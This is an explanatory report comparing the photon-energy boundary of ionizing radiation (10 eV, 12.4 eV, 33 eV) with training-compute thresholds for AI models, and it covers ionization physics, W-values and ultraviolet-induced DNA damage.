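# Photon-energy thresholds and AI capability thresholds: when a fixed cutoff defines a hazard class

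## What a regulatory threshold does

A regulatory threshold is a number that determines whom or what a rule covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a simple decision rule in which a regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. Radiation protection has long used a fixed photon energy to separate ionizing from non-ionizing radiation, which some documents put at 10 electronvolts and others at 33. Since 2023, governments have set similar thresholds for artificial intelligence, at 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model.

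Photon-energy and AI capability thresholds each fix one quantity, but the value at which harm becomes possible varies with other factors. The energy needed to knock an electron out of a molecule differs from one molecule to the next, so ionization doesn't begin at a single photon energy. The danger of an AI model depends on the task, on any training after the main run and on how people use the model, and a count of operations captures little of this. Both fields therefore face the problem of whether a fixed cutoff can still define a hazard class.

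Light, radio waves, X-rays and gamma rays all deliver their energy in separate packets called photons. Physicists measure a photon's energy in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a potential difference of one volt. A photon's energy is E = hc/λ, where h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light and λ is the wavelength, so photons with shorter wavelengths have more energy. The energy in electronvolts is about 1,240 divided by the wavelength in nanometres, so a photon of green light at 500 nanometres has about 2.5 eV.

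Ionizing an atom or molecule means removing an electron from it, and the minimum energy needed is called its ionization energy. Except in very intense laser beams, a single photon has to supply all of that energy. A brighter lamp emits more photons, but they ionize nothing if each one carries too little energy. Radiation protection therefore classifies radiation by photon energy, not just by the strength of the beam. However, caesium has a much lower ionization energy than hydrogen, so some photons can ionize caesium but not hydrogen.

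The AI threshold instead applies to training compute. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a computer adjusts as it works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, which executes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, which real training runs do not sustain, a developer would need about 53,000 such chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in a week.

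Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, usually takes around 1% of the compute of the main training run. Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that the various improvements made after the main run can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Two models with almost the same total training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

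Writers on AI and writers on radiation rarely discuss each other's thresholds. *Artificial Intelligence and radiation protection* (Andresz, Zéphir and colleagues, 2023) discusses machine learning as a tool for radiation protection professionals. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* comes closer, arguing that AI policy should pay more attention to the measurement science and institutions that grew up around chemical and radiological hazards. Five searches, two of preprints and three of the open web, found no published work that compares the photon-energy boundary with AI thresholds, so this section makes the comparison. It is an analogy, and facts about photons are not evidence about AI models, but it suggests questions to ask about both kinds of threshold.

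### Four uses of a number

A rule can use a number to define a class. In Florida, anyone who possesses more than 28 grams of cocaine is guilty of trafficking, even if there is no evidence of a sale. *Regulation by generalization* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2007) gives this example in defending regulation by proxy, which uses a measurable quantity in place of the danger a rule is meant to address. A heavy user who has stocked up for personal use is a trafficker under this law, and no evidence about his intentions will change that. The photon-energy boundary works in the same way. Radiation above it is ionizing by definition, regardless of what it strikes.

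A number can instead raise a presumption, so that officials treat a thing as belonging to a class unless someone shows that it doesn't. The European Union's AI Act does this at 10^25 operations. A presumption can be rebutted and a definition can't, a difference that American courts have had trouble with. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a University of Connecticut rule that charged students higher non-resident fees throughout their degree if they had an out-of-state address in the year before enrolling, with no chance to prove they had genuinely moved. Two years later the Court abandoned the doctrine behind that ruling, because nearly all legislation classifies imprecisely and the same objection would have invalidated most of it. Schauer and Zeckhauser agree with the later decision, arguing that Connecticut had simply made a residency rule that was overbroad, as all rules are.

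They also doubt that a chance to contest intent protects people as much as it seems to. Illinois, unlike Florida, requires proof in each case that the defendant meant to sell. But an Illinois jury may infer intent from the quantity alone, so, they argue, a user who didn't mean to sell is just as likely to be convicted there as in Florida. By the same reasoning, a presumption about AI models would differ from a definition only if regulators were willing to consider other evidence and give it weight.

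The third use is to select cases for closer study. Travellers may take any amount of cash into or out of the United States, but they must report amounts over $10,000, since people who carry large sums are more likely than others to be laundering money. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigates further only if it does. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as a similar "initial filter" that leads to tests of the model itself. Bommasani and colleagues largely agree, with the proviso "if training compute thresholds are used at all".

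Lastly, a number can cap an activity, as speed limits and the dose limits in American radiation rules do. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300* explains that the radiation rules also require operators to keep exposure below the limit as low as reasonably achievable. For AI, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) examines limits on how many chips a data centre may link together, or how fast the links may be. A developer could get round such a cap by splitting one training run into smaller jobs that each stay within it. A cap can be sensible even if nothing in particular happens at the capped value, just as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour can be sensible even though driving is not suddenly dangerous at 66.

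The four uses require different degrees of accuracy. If crossing the threshold only means that a developer must register a model, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company caught by mistake faces some extra paperwork. Heim and Koessler state the general principle that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final the duties it triggers should be. A definition requires the most accurate threshold because it is the most final use, with no later step at which anyone could correct a mistake.

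### Hazard, risk and two kinds of error

A hazard is something that can do harm, and risk concerns how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In *Hazard vs. Risk*, an explainer by the European Union's food safety authority (EFSA), a shark in the sea is a hazard and swimming with it is a risk. However, disciplines use the terms differently and no standard definition exists, according to *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk* by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR).

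Because of this distinction, a cutoff based on a quantity like photon energy or training compute could at best track hazard. An X-ray photon has the same energy in a shielded room as in a crowded one, and a model's training compute is the same on a locked server as in the hands of a criminal. Heim and Koessler describe the links between compute and risk as a chain of imperfect correlations, in which compute correlates with loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), loss with capability, and capability with risk. The last link is especially loose because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can cope with an attack. A cutoff should therefore be judged by whether it can define a hazard class, meaning a set of things that a rule treats alike because they can cause the same kind of harm.

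Any threshold set on a proxy will produce two kinds of error: false positives, which are harmless cases above the threshold, and false negatives, which are dangerous cases below it. Suppose developers have released 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. Of these, 12 models fall above a high threshold, 7 of them dangerous, and 30 fall above a low one, 9 of them dangerous. Suppose also that a missed dangerous model does society 10 units of harm, a needless safety test 1 unit and a needless ban 5. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any such threshold.

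| | High line | Low line |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the line | 12 | 30 |
| False positives | 5 | 21 |
| False negatives | 3 | 1 |
| Cost of errors if the line triggers a test | 35 | 31 |
| Cost of errors if the line triggers a ban | 55 | 115 |

If the line triggers a test, the low line is slightly better than the high one. If it triggers a ban, the low line does more than twice as much harm as the high one, even though the models and the mistakes are the same in both cases. Where a line belongs therefore depends on what it is for. Schauer and Zeckhauser likewise say that the best regulatory choice weighs how often each kind of error occurs and how much it matters. They add that using a proxy introduces a second source of error. If officials establish the proxy correctly 99% of the time, and the proxy indicates the real wrong 99% of the time, the chance of penalising someone who did nothing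 wrong is close to 2%.

### Five conditions for a hazard class

A regulatory threshold can be useful even if it misclassifies some cases. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes rules as entrenched generalizations, which officials follow even when the generalization fails to serve its purpose. His example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, which allows some reckless adults to drive and bars some careful fifteen-year-olds. The rule is workable even though turning sixteen does not make a person able to drive. The claim that a cutoff defines a hazard class is stronger, since it means that the things above the cutoff belong together because of what they can do.

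This report tests the argument that a fixed cutoff can support that stronger claim if five conditions hold: mechanism, ordering, stability, separation and measurability. It compiles the list from concerns raised in both fields. A cutoff that fails some of the conditions may still be a good filter or a sensible cap.

*Mechanism* means that crossing the value introduces a distinct cause of harm. Ionization is one such cause, because a single photon can remove an electron from a given molecule only if it carries enough energy. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether compute has a comparable inflection point, at which a model's risk profile changes. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds are discrete. Abilities sometimes seem to jump as models grow, but Heim and Koessler caution that a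 jump may reflect coarse measurement. A test that gives credit only for fully correct answers can show a sudden jump even when a finer test would show gradual improvement.

The second condition, *ordering*, is that more of the quantity must mean more hazard, whatever the target. If one model is more dangerous than another in biology but less dangerous in hacking, no single scale can rank them. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, allowed for this by setting a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters more.

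*Stability* requires that the critical value does not change over time. Hydrogen's ionization energy is constant, but the compute needed for a given ability falls as developers find better methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. It lists other ways a model can gain ability without much more training compute, such as learning from a stronger model's outputs or spending more computation on each answer. Regulators may therefore need to move the threshold without knowing in which direction. These changes are reasons to lower it, but Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it: models above the threshold may prove harmless, and as computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers ever smaller companies.

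*Separation* means that few real cases lie near the line. When the gap around the line is wide, the line's exact position within it hardly matters, and a small measurement error will not misclassify anything. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) report that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and only 2 were above 10^26, so nearly all the models over the lower line were within a factor of ten of it. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, which would still leave roughly half of them in that band. A line set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would capture a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. But whether a model exceeds such a line depends on what other developers have built, which makes the line an awkward basis for judging what the model itself can do.

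*Measurability*, finally, means that an outsider can determine the quantity before harm occurs. Training compute does best on this criterion. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas tests require a model, and effects on the public can be measured only after release. An outsider would find the estimate harder to check, and may need access to the records of whoever runs the computers. Heim and Koessler concede that the field has no standard method of counting compute, though they think the details matter little while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. Their argument is weaker for models near the threshold, where the counting method could determine which side a model falls on.

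## The 10 eV and 33 eV boundaries of ionizing radiation

The boundary between ionizing and non-ionizing radiation lies in the far ultraviolet, where photons have more energy than those in ground-level sunlight but less than those in X-rays. Open Oregon's textbook chapter *Ionization Defined* puts the conventional boundary between 10 eV and 33 eV. The lower figure is roughly the minimum energy needed for ionization, while the higher one is an average that physicists use when measuring radiation doses and makes a poor boundary.

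Some documents give a wavelength instead of an energy. The formula E = hc/λ converts one to the other, with hc equal to about 1,240 eV nm, or 1,239.84 by the conversion factor that Martin, Musgrove and colleagues used in compiling ionization energies for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The three figures that matter here are then:

- 10 eV corresponds to 1,240 / 10 = 124 nm.
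- 100 nm corresponds to 1,240 / 100 = 12.4 eV.
- 33 eV corresponds to 1,240 / 33, or about 38 nm.

A rule that covers wavelengths of 100 nm or less therefore covers photon energies of 12.4 eV or more.

### Where the figures come from

*Questions and Answers about Biological Effects and Potential Hazards of Radiofrequency Electromagnetic Fields* (Cleveland and Ulcek, 1999), a booklet for the public from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes 10 eV as "considered to be the minimum photon energy capable of causing ionization". It does not specify a target molecule, but this makes little difference for mobile phones. A photon at 1 gigahertz, a typical mobile phone frequency, has about 0.000004 eV, which is less than 10 eV by a factor of more than two million. Phone radiation would still be classed as non-ionizing if the minimum were 5 eV or 50 eV.

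*Health Issues* (Hudson, 2017), a lecture for radio engineers at Washington State University, gives an even looser figure for the energy needed to ionize, "somewhat more than 1 eV". Taken literally, that would make visible light ionizing, since its photons have energies between about 1.7 and 3.1 eV. But the lecture is about radio waves, whose photon energies are far below any of these values.

The European Union's figure has legal force. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2014), which sets basic safety standards for the member states, defines ionising radiation as energy transferred by particles, or by electromagnetic waves "of a wavelength of 100 nanometres or less", capable of producing ions directly or indirectly. A photon of 11 eV has a wavelength of about 113 nanometres, so it is ionizing by the FCC's figure but non-ionizing under the directive.

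An earlier directive, from 1996, also used the 100 nm limit. Tschurlovits criticised that definition in *What is "ionizing radiation"?*, a conference paper from the same period, arguing that it extends to much lower energies than the rest of the standards deal with and that a legal text should leave less room for misreading. He preferred the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, which has no numerical limit and counts radiation as ionizing if it can produce ion pairs (a freed electron and the positive ion it leaves behind) in biological material. South Africa now uses almost the same words, also without a number, in a definition that took effect in June 2025 and is reproduced in acts.co.za's *ionizing radiation*.

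The 33 eV figure comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to *Radiation*, an archived page on the agency's website, each ionization releases about 33 eV, which the surrounding material absorbs. The page describes ionizing radiation only as having enough energy to remove tightly bound electrons, and gives no threshold. Whoever first put the boundary at 33 eV seems to have mistaken the energy released per ionization for a threshold.

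Other bodies define ionizing radiation without giving a number. IUPAC's *ionizing radiation* (2025), an entry in its international compendium of chemical terms, covers photons with more energy than those of ultraviolet light. By a common convention, ultraviolet runs from 400 nm down to 10 nm, or 3.1 to 124 eV, so on a literal reading IUPAC's definition starts at 124 eV and excludes the whole disputed band. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Ionizing radiation* also lists ultraviolet as non-ionizing. NCRP's *Science of RF*, a public information page from an American radiation protection council, instead groups ultraviolet with X-rays and gamma rays as ionizing. Neither "ionizing" nor "non-ionizing" fits all of ultraviolet, because its photon energies span a fortyfold range.

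Tschurlovits also quotes two national standards that address this difficulty. A German standard of 1980 gives no limiting energy because that energy depends on the gas. An Austrian standard of 1995 acknowledges that no physical boundary is possible, for much the same reason, but sets one at 5,000 eV.

| Source | Where ionizing photons begin | Photon energy | Wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson | "Somewhat more than 1 eV" | Just over 1 eV | Under 1,240 nm |
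| Cleveland and Ulcek | 10 eV | 10 eV | 124 nm |
| Council of the European Union | 100 nm | 12.4 eV | 100 nm |
| Open Oregon | Between 10 and 33 eV | 10–33 eV | 124–38 nm |
| IUPAC | Above ultraviolet | About 124 eV | 10 nm |
| Austrian standard, in Tschurlovits | 5,000 eV | 5,000 eV | 0.25 nm |

The International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements (ICRU), which defines the quantities that radiation scientists use, has long treated the cutoff as a matter of convenience. In its 1980 report, which Tschurlovits quotes, it noted that low-energy photons "may be ionizing in one medium but not in another". In *Fundamental Quantities and Units for Ionizing Radiation (Revised)* (2011), it still tied the value to the application and suggested that 10 eV "might be appropriate for radiobiology". This figure refers to the energy that radiation can transfer to a material. That energy equals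 the photon's energy when a molecule absorbs a photon whole, but it can differ from the energy carried by other kinds of radiation. A slow neutron, for example, has far less than 1 eV of kinetic energy, but the commission counts it as ionizing if it can set off a nuclear reaction that releases ionizing radiation.

### Ionization energies and the W-value

The table below gives the ionization energies of several atoms and molecules. The values for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms come from NIST's *Ground levels and ionization energies for the neutral atoms*, and the rest are standard values for isolated atoms or molecules in a gas. Guanine is one of the four bases in DNA.

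| Target | Ionization energy (eV) | Longest wavelength that ionizes it (nm) | Can a 10 eV photon ionize it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium atom | 3.89 | 319 | Yes |
| Guanine | About 7.8 | 159 | Yes |
| Carbon atom | 11.26 | 110 | No |
| Oxygen molecule | 12.07 | 103 | No |
| Water vapour | 12.62 | 98 | No |
| Hydrogen atom | 13.60 | 91 | No |
| Oxygen atom | 13.62 | 91 | No |
| Nitrogen atom | 14.53 | 85 | No |
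| Nitrogen molecule | 15.58 | 80 | No |

Caesium is an extreme case, and Tschurlovits sets it aside, along with other metals that ionize at around 4 eV, because they have no bearing on biological effects. But guanine matters to biology, and a 9 eV photon could ionize an isolated guanine molecule even though it counts as non-ionizing under any boundary of 10 eV or higher. Conversely, under a 10 eV boundary, an 11 eV photon counts as ionizing even though it cannot ionize water vapour or any of the four atoms that make up most of the body. The European boundary of 12.4 eV happens to be very close to the ionization energy of water vapour, so it fits water better than 10 eV does, but DNA slightly worse.

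These values are for gases, and tissue is mostly liquid. In a liquid, neighbouring molecules can lower the energy needed to free an electron. Ionization is also harder to distinguish from excitation, in which an electron moves to a higher energy level but stays bound. ICRU gives this difficulty as a reason for adopting a fixed cutoff. Even for pure water, then, physicists have no single exact value that they can apply to the body.

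The 33 eV figure is a W-value, the average energy that a charged particle spends per ion pair formed in a gas. A fast electron travelling through air collides with many molecules. Some collisions knock out an electron, while others only excite a molecule or set it moving. If an electron starts with energy E and produces N ion pairs on average before it stops, the W-value is

W = E / N.

Seltzer (2016), in *New ICRU Recommendations on Key Data for Ionizing Radiation Dosimetry*, reports that the W-value in dry air, the average energy spent per ion pair, is 33.97 eV for electrons, with an uncertainty of 0.12 eV, and 34.44 eV for protons. An electron that starts with 10,000 eV therefore produces about 294 ion pairs. Removing one electron from an air molecule takes roughly 15 eV, so 294 ionizations take about 4,400 eV. The rest, more than half of the original energy, goes into collisions that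 don't ionize anything or into the motion of the freed electrons.

A single photon can ionize a molecule without carrying this average amount of energy. A 13 eV photon has enough energy to ionize a molecule of water vapour. A 33 eV photon can do the same and leave the freed electron with about 20 eV, which is enough to ionize a second molecule. 33 eV is not the ionization threshold of water or of anything else in the table.

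The W-value also rises above 33 eV at low energies, where a boundary would be drawn. Tschurlovits, citing an older ICRU report, gives about 33 eV for electrons in air that start with 100 eV or more, but over 1,000 eV for electrons that start with less than 15 eV. At 1,000 eV per ion pair, a hundred electrons of 15 eV would produce one or two ion pairs in total, so nearly all of them would lose their energy without ionizing a molecule.

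Physicists need the W-value to turn an electrical measurement into a dose. An ionization chamber holds a small volume of air between two electrodes, which collect the charge freed by radiation. Suppose a chamber holds 0.72 milligrams of air and collects 21.2 billionths of a coulomb. Dividing by the charge of one electron gives about 1.3 × 10^11 ion pairs. At 33.97 eV each, they represent 7.2 × 10^-7 joules, so the air has absorbed one joule per kilogram. A 1% error in the W-value would produce a 1% error in the dose, which is why Seltzer and his colleagues care about the second decimal place. Physicists cannot use 10 eV for this calculation or 33 eV to predict whether a photon can ionize a molecule.

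### Why energy per photon matters

Molecules generally absorb light one photon at a time, in what Hudson calls "pretty much an 'all or nothing' affair". A one-watt beam of green light delivers about 2.5 × 10^18 photons a second, but each has about 10 eV less than the energy needed to ionize water vapour. Molecules that absorb these photons lose the energy, mostly as heat, long before another photon arrives.

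Total energy, by contrast, is a very poor guide to the harm that ionizing radiation does. The unit of absorbed dose is the gray (Gy), equal to one joule per kilogram. A dose of 4 Gy to the whole body within a short time kills roughly half of the people who receive it, if they get no medical treatment. Yet tissue takes about 3,500 joules per kilogram to warm by one degree Celsius, so the rise in temperature is

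4 / 3,500 ≈ 0.001 °C.

In a 70-kilogram person, the dose of 4 joules per kilogram comes to 280 joules, about as much heat as the body gains from two millilitres of coffee at 70 °C. The US legal limit for mobile phones, according to NCRP, is 1.6 watts per kilogram averaged over one gram of tissue. At that limit, the gram absorbs the same energy per kilogram every two and a half seconds, and the main result is slight warming.

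The difference is that ionizing radiation concentrates its energy in individual molecules. If the W-value for air is a rough guide to tissue, 4 Gy produces about 700,000 ion pairs in a cell weighing a billionth of a gram. The EPA's page *Radiation* notes that 33 eV is more than enough to break the bond between two carbon atoms. But such a bond typically takes only about 3.6 eV to break, so a photon doesn't have to be ionizing to break it. Some ultraviolet photons well below the boundary have enough energy to alter molecules without ionizing them, which is part of why ultraviolet light is harmful.

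Very intense lasers are an exception to the rule that brightness does not matter. If enough photons reach a molecule almost at once, it can absorb several together and lose an electron, a process called multiphoton ionization. A common green laser emits photons of 2.33 eV. Five of them add up to 11.7 eV, too little to ionize water vapour, but six add up to 14 eV, which is enough. When ionization takes n photons, its rate is roughly proportional to the nth power of the light's intensity. Here n is six, so cutting the intensity to a tenth cuts the rate to about a millionth.

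Because the rate falls so steeply, multiphoton ionization is negligible in ordinary light. It typically takes 10^12 watts per square centimetre or more, whereas full sunlight provides about 0.1. But eye surgeons routinely use it to cut the cornea, with infrared laser pulses that last less than a trillionth of a second. The photons carry only about 1.2 eV each, yet the pulses ionize the tissue at the point of focus. The European directive's 100 nm limit leaves this light outside the ionizing class, even though it cuts by ionization. Laser safety rules instead take account of power and pulse length, which determine the danger here.

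### Exposure in the disputed band

Photons between 10 and 33 eV rarely reach anyone because air absorbs them. The average distance that a photon travels before absorption is

ℓ = 1 / (nσ),

where n is the number of molecules per cubic centimetre and σ is the effective target area of each molecule. Air at ground level has about 2.5 × 10^19 molecules per cubic centimetre. For most photon energies between 16 and 33 eV, the target area is around 2 × 10^-17 square centimetres. The average distance is then about 0.02 millimetres, less than the width of a human hair, and practically no photons get through a whole millimetre of air.

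Below 16 eV, the distances vary more. Oxygen absorbs unusually weakly near 10.2 eV, where a photon might travel 20 centimetres through perfectly dry air, but the water vapour in an ordinary room reduces this to a few millimetres. Any photons that did reach the skin would stop in its outer layer of dead cells. In a physics textbook that Tschurlovits quotes, Attix (1986) excludes these "marginally ionizing" rays from radiological physics because they penetrate matter even less than visible light does.

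The Sun emits many photons between 10 and 33 eV, but the upper atmosphere absorbs them. On the ground, they come mainly from specialised equipment. Chemists use helium lamps that emit 21.2 eV photons to study how tightly electrons are bound in molecules, and physicists produce the same wavelengths at particle accelerators. Both have to work in a vacuum because air would absorb the light before it reached the sample, and the walls of the vacuum chamber also shield people outside.

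Safety inspectors carry hand-held gas detectors with lamps that emit photons of up to 10.6 eV, which is between the American and European figures. These photons can ionize benzene, a toxic vapour with an ionization energy of about 9.2 eV, but not the oxygen, nitrogen or water vapour in the air. The detector senses the benzene by measuring the current from its ions. The lamp emits ionizing radiation by the FCC's figure but not under the 100 nm limit. This disagreement does not affect the inspector's health, since the light stays inside the sensor.

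Other provisions of the directive matter more in practice than the 100 nm limit. The directive applies only to situations in which the risk from exposure "cannot be disregarded from a radiation protection point of view". It specifically covers the use of electrical equipment that emits ionising radiation and has components working at more than 5,000 volts. An electron accelerated through 5,000 volts can produce a photon of at most 5,000 eV, about 400 times the energy at the 100 nm limit. The Austrian definition also uses 5,000 eV. A photon of that energy travels about 20 centimetres through air on average, compared with about two millimetres at 1,000 eV. Both thresholds are close to the energy at which X-rays begin to reach people outside a machine, which is far above the energy at which ionization starts.

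### The boundary under the five conditions

The 33 eV boundary fails the *mechanism* criterion outright because no new physical process begins at that energy. Boundaries at 10 and 12.4 eV do better because ionization is a distinct cause of harm. But the energy needed to ionize a molecule ranges from about 8 eV for guanine to nearly 16 eV for nitrogen gas, so either number is a compromise. Intense lasers can also ionize molecules with photons below either boundary.

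The condition of *ordering* holds for the ability to ionize, but not for harm to people. A 12 eV photon can ionize any molecule that an 11 eV photon can, so a single scale works for every target. For harm, Tschurlovits lists six factors that affect whether radiation produces an ion pair of biological importance, and enough energy to free an electron is only one of them. Another is whether the radiation penetrates to the place where it could do damage. A 20 eV photon can ionize far more kinds of molecule than a 5 eV ultraviolet photon, but the 5 eV photon is much more likely to reach living skin.

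The boundary's clearest success is its stability. Ionization energies are constants, and the published numbers change little. The European limit was 100 nm in 1996 and remained so in the 2013 directive. Seltzer reports that the recommended W-value for protons rose by 0.6%, while the value for electrons stayed the same. Such changes come from better measurements and do not make any source of radiation more dangerous.

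*Measurability* causes little difficulty. A spectrometer can measure the wavelengths a lamp emits before anyone is exposed to it. An X-ray tube's operating voltage sets its maximum photon energy, so an inspector can determine that maximum without switching the tube on.

The boundary also has excellent *separation*, meaning that few real exposures fall near it, and this probably explains why the competing definitions have caused so little trouble. Some mercury lamps emit ultraviolet photons of 6.7 eV, which can travel a useful distance through air. Above that energy, hardly any photons reach people until X-rays of a few thousand electronvolts. Regulators could put the line at 10, 12.4, 33 or even 1,000 eV and nearly every real exposure would stay in the same class, though this is an inference from how air absorbs photons. There is no such gap among AI models around 10^25 operations, so a threefold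 change in the cutoff, which matters little between 10 and 33 eV, could reclassify many of the models that Kumar and Manning counted.

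## Ultraviolet light, a carcinogen below the boundary

Hardly any photons in ground-level sunlight exceed 4.3 eV, less than half of even the 10 eV boundary, but sunlight is still the main cause of skin cancer. *Ultraviolet*, a public information page from the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), describes ultraviolet as non-ionizing and lists melanoma and two other skin cancers among the effects of long-term exposure.

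Photobiologists divide ultraviolet into three bands. UVA covers 315 to 400 nm (3.1 to 3.9 eV) and UVB covers 280 to 315 nm (3.9 to 4.4 eV). UVC runs from 280 nm down to 100 nm, or 12.4 eV, where ionizing radiation begins in European law. The atmosphere absorbs all the Sun's UVC, so people encounter it only from artificial sources such as welding arcs and disinfection lamps.

### From photon to mutation

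DNA stores information in a sequence of four bases. Two of them, cytosine (C) and thymine (T), are pyrimidines, and most ultraviolet damage occurs where two pyrimidines are next to each other on the same strand.

The damage begins when a DNA base absorbs a photon. According to ICNIRP (2010), DNA absorbs most strongly at around 260 nm, and its absorption falls by several orders of magnitude across the UVB band. UVB makes up only about 5% of the ultraviolet that reaches the ground, and UVA makes up the rest. But UVB causes more mutations because DNA absorbs it more efficiently, according to *The Role of Altered Nucleotide Excision Repair and UVB-Induced DNA Damage*.

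A UVB photon of about 4 eV has too little energy to ionize any of the four bases, so it only excites the one that absorbs it. The excited base usually loses the energy as heat within about a trillionth of a second, with no lasting effect.

Occasionally the excited base reacts with its neighbour first. Each pyrimidine has a double bond between the carbon atoms labelled C5 and C6. Both double bonds open, and the four carbon atoms join into a ring that locks the two bases together, forming a cyclobutane pyrimidine dimer. *Photocarcinogenesis of the skin* also describes a product in which the C6 atom of one base bonds to the C4 atom of the other. That product is more likely to cause a mutation, but cells repair it faster, so dimers are more abundant.

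Cells remove dimers by cutting out a short stretch of the damaged strand and rebuilding it using the opposite strand as a template. People with xeroderma pigmentosum, a rare inherited disorder, have a defect in this repair system and often develop skin cancer in childhood. Even in healthy people the repair is slow, because a dimer hardly distorts the DNA. *The effect of flanking bases* gives the half-life of dimers in human cells as about 24 hours.

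In that time, a cytosine inside a dimer can turn into uracil, which pairs with adenine as thymine does. If the cell copies its DNA before repairing the dimer, the enzyme polymerase eta copies past the damage and places adenine opposite the uracil, where guanine should be. The next round of copying pairs that adenine with thymine, so the original C has become a T, and no repair enzyme can recognise it as an error. If the dimer contained two cytosines, CC can become TT, a change so typical of ultraviolet that biologists treat it as a signature.

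Most mutations of this kind have no effect, but some disable a gene that restrains cell division. UV light can therefore contribute to cancer without ionizing anything. Researchers have found C-to-T changes in one such gene, *TP53*, both in human skin tumours and in the sun-damaged patches that can precede them. Pfeifer (2020), in *Mechanisms of UV-induced mutations and skin cancer*, says these dimers play a major role in the mutations behind sunlight-related skin cancer.

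### Evidence from people

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies agents by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. In 1992, after assessing more than 1,000 studies, IARC concluded that solar radiation causes melanoma and other skin cancers in humans and put it in Group 1, the category for proven human carcinogens, where it remains. X-rays and gamma rays are also in Group 1, so the category includes radiation from both sides of the ionizing boundary. Being in the same group doesn't imply that an hour of sunshine is as dangerous as an hour of X-rays.

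IARC added tanning devices to Group 1 in 2009. IARC's *Sunbeds and UV Radiation* (2009) reports a combined analysis of more than 20 epidemiological studies, in which people who began using the devices before age 30 had a 75% higher risk of melanoma. An increase of that size would raise a 2% lifetime chance of melanoma to 3.5%. The working group also found sufficient evidence that the devices increase the risk of melanoma of the eye.

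People who use sunbeds may also sunbathe more, which could inflate the 75% figure. But ultraviolet also causes cancer in animal experiments, where researchers control the exposure, and human tumours carry its signature mutations. Confounding might therefore change the size of the estimate but is unlikely to account for all of it.

Melanoma is the most dangerous of the three common skin cancers and the rarest. About 90% of skin cancer cases are basal cell or squamous cell cancers, according to ICNIRP's statement on workers. The main risk factors for squamous cell cancer seem to be lifetime ultraviolet exposure and skin that tans poorly. Outdoor workers receive three to five times as much ultraviolet light in a year as indoor workers at the same latitude.

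### Strand breaks from low-energy electrons

Even ionizing radiation does some of its damage without ionizing DNA. Gao, Zheng and Sanche (2021), in *Low-Energy Electron Damage to Condensed-Phase DNA and Its Constituents*, estimate that radiation frees about 40,000 electrons in tissue for every million electronvolts it deposits. Most of these electrons have less than 20 eV of energy, most commonly 9 or 10 eV. Until 2000, the conventional view was that an electron had to ionize or excite DNA to damage it.

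In *Resonant Formation of DNA Strand Breaks*, published that year, Boudaïffa, Cloutier and colleagues fired electrons of 3 to 20 eV at DNA. They used plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, spread in a thin, dry film inside a vacuum chamber. An intact plasmid is tightly coiled. A break in one strand lets it relax into an open ring, and breaks in both strands at nearly the same place turn it into a straight piece. The three shapes move through a gel at different speeds, so the experimenters could separate them and count the breaks.

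They found substantial numbers of single- and double-strand breaks, even at electron energies well below the ionization threshold. The number of breaks also peaked at particular energies, whereas ordinary collisions would have produced a smooth rise. The group proposed that a molecule in the DNA briefly captures the electron in an empty orbital, creating an unstable negative ion that can fall apart and break a chemical bond. The capture works only if the electron's energy matches that of the orbital, which explains the peaks.

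Later experiments extended the finding to lower and higher energies. Gao and colleagues report that Martin and colleagues found peaks in single-strand breaks at 0.8 and 2.2 eV. In short DNA strands bombarded with electrons of 5 to 10 eV, breaks were most frequent between 7.0 and 8.4 eV, according to *Length and Energy Dependence of Low-Energy Electron-Induced Strand Breaks in Poly(A) DNA*, so a 10 eV electron was less damaging than an 8 eV one. In *Cross Sections for Low-Energy (10–50 eV) Electron Damage to DNA*, Boudaïffa, Cloutier and colleagues (2002) found that the effective target area a plasmid presents to an electron varied by less than a third between 10 and 50 eV, a range that includes the whole disputed band of the ionizing boundary.

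A double-strand break is much harder for a cell to repair than a single-strand break, and it was not obvious how one slow electron could cause it. Kumar, Sevilla and Sanche (2024), in *How a Single 5 eV Electron Can Induce Double-Strand Breaks in DNA*, calculated that a 5 eV electron can do this. In the mechanism that Gao and colleagues describe, a base captures the electron and then releases it, which damages the base. The electron moves to the opposite strand, where it is captured again and causes damage there too.

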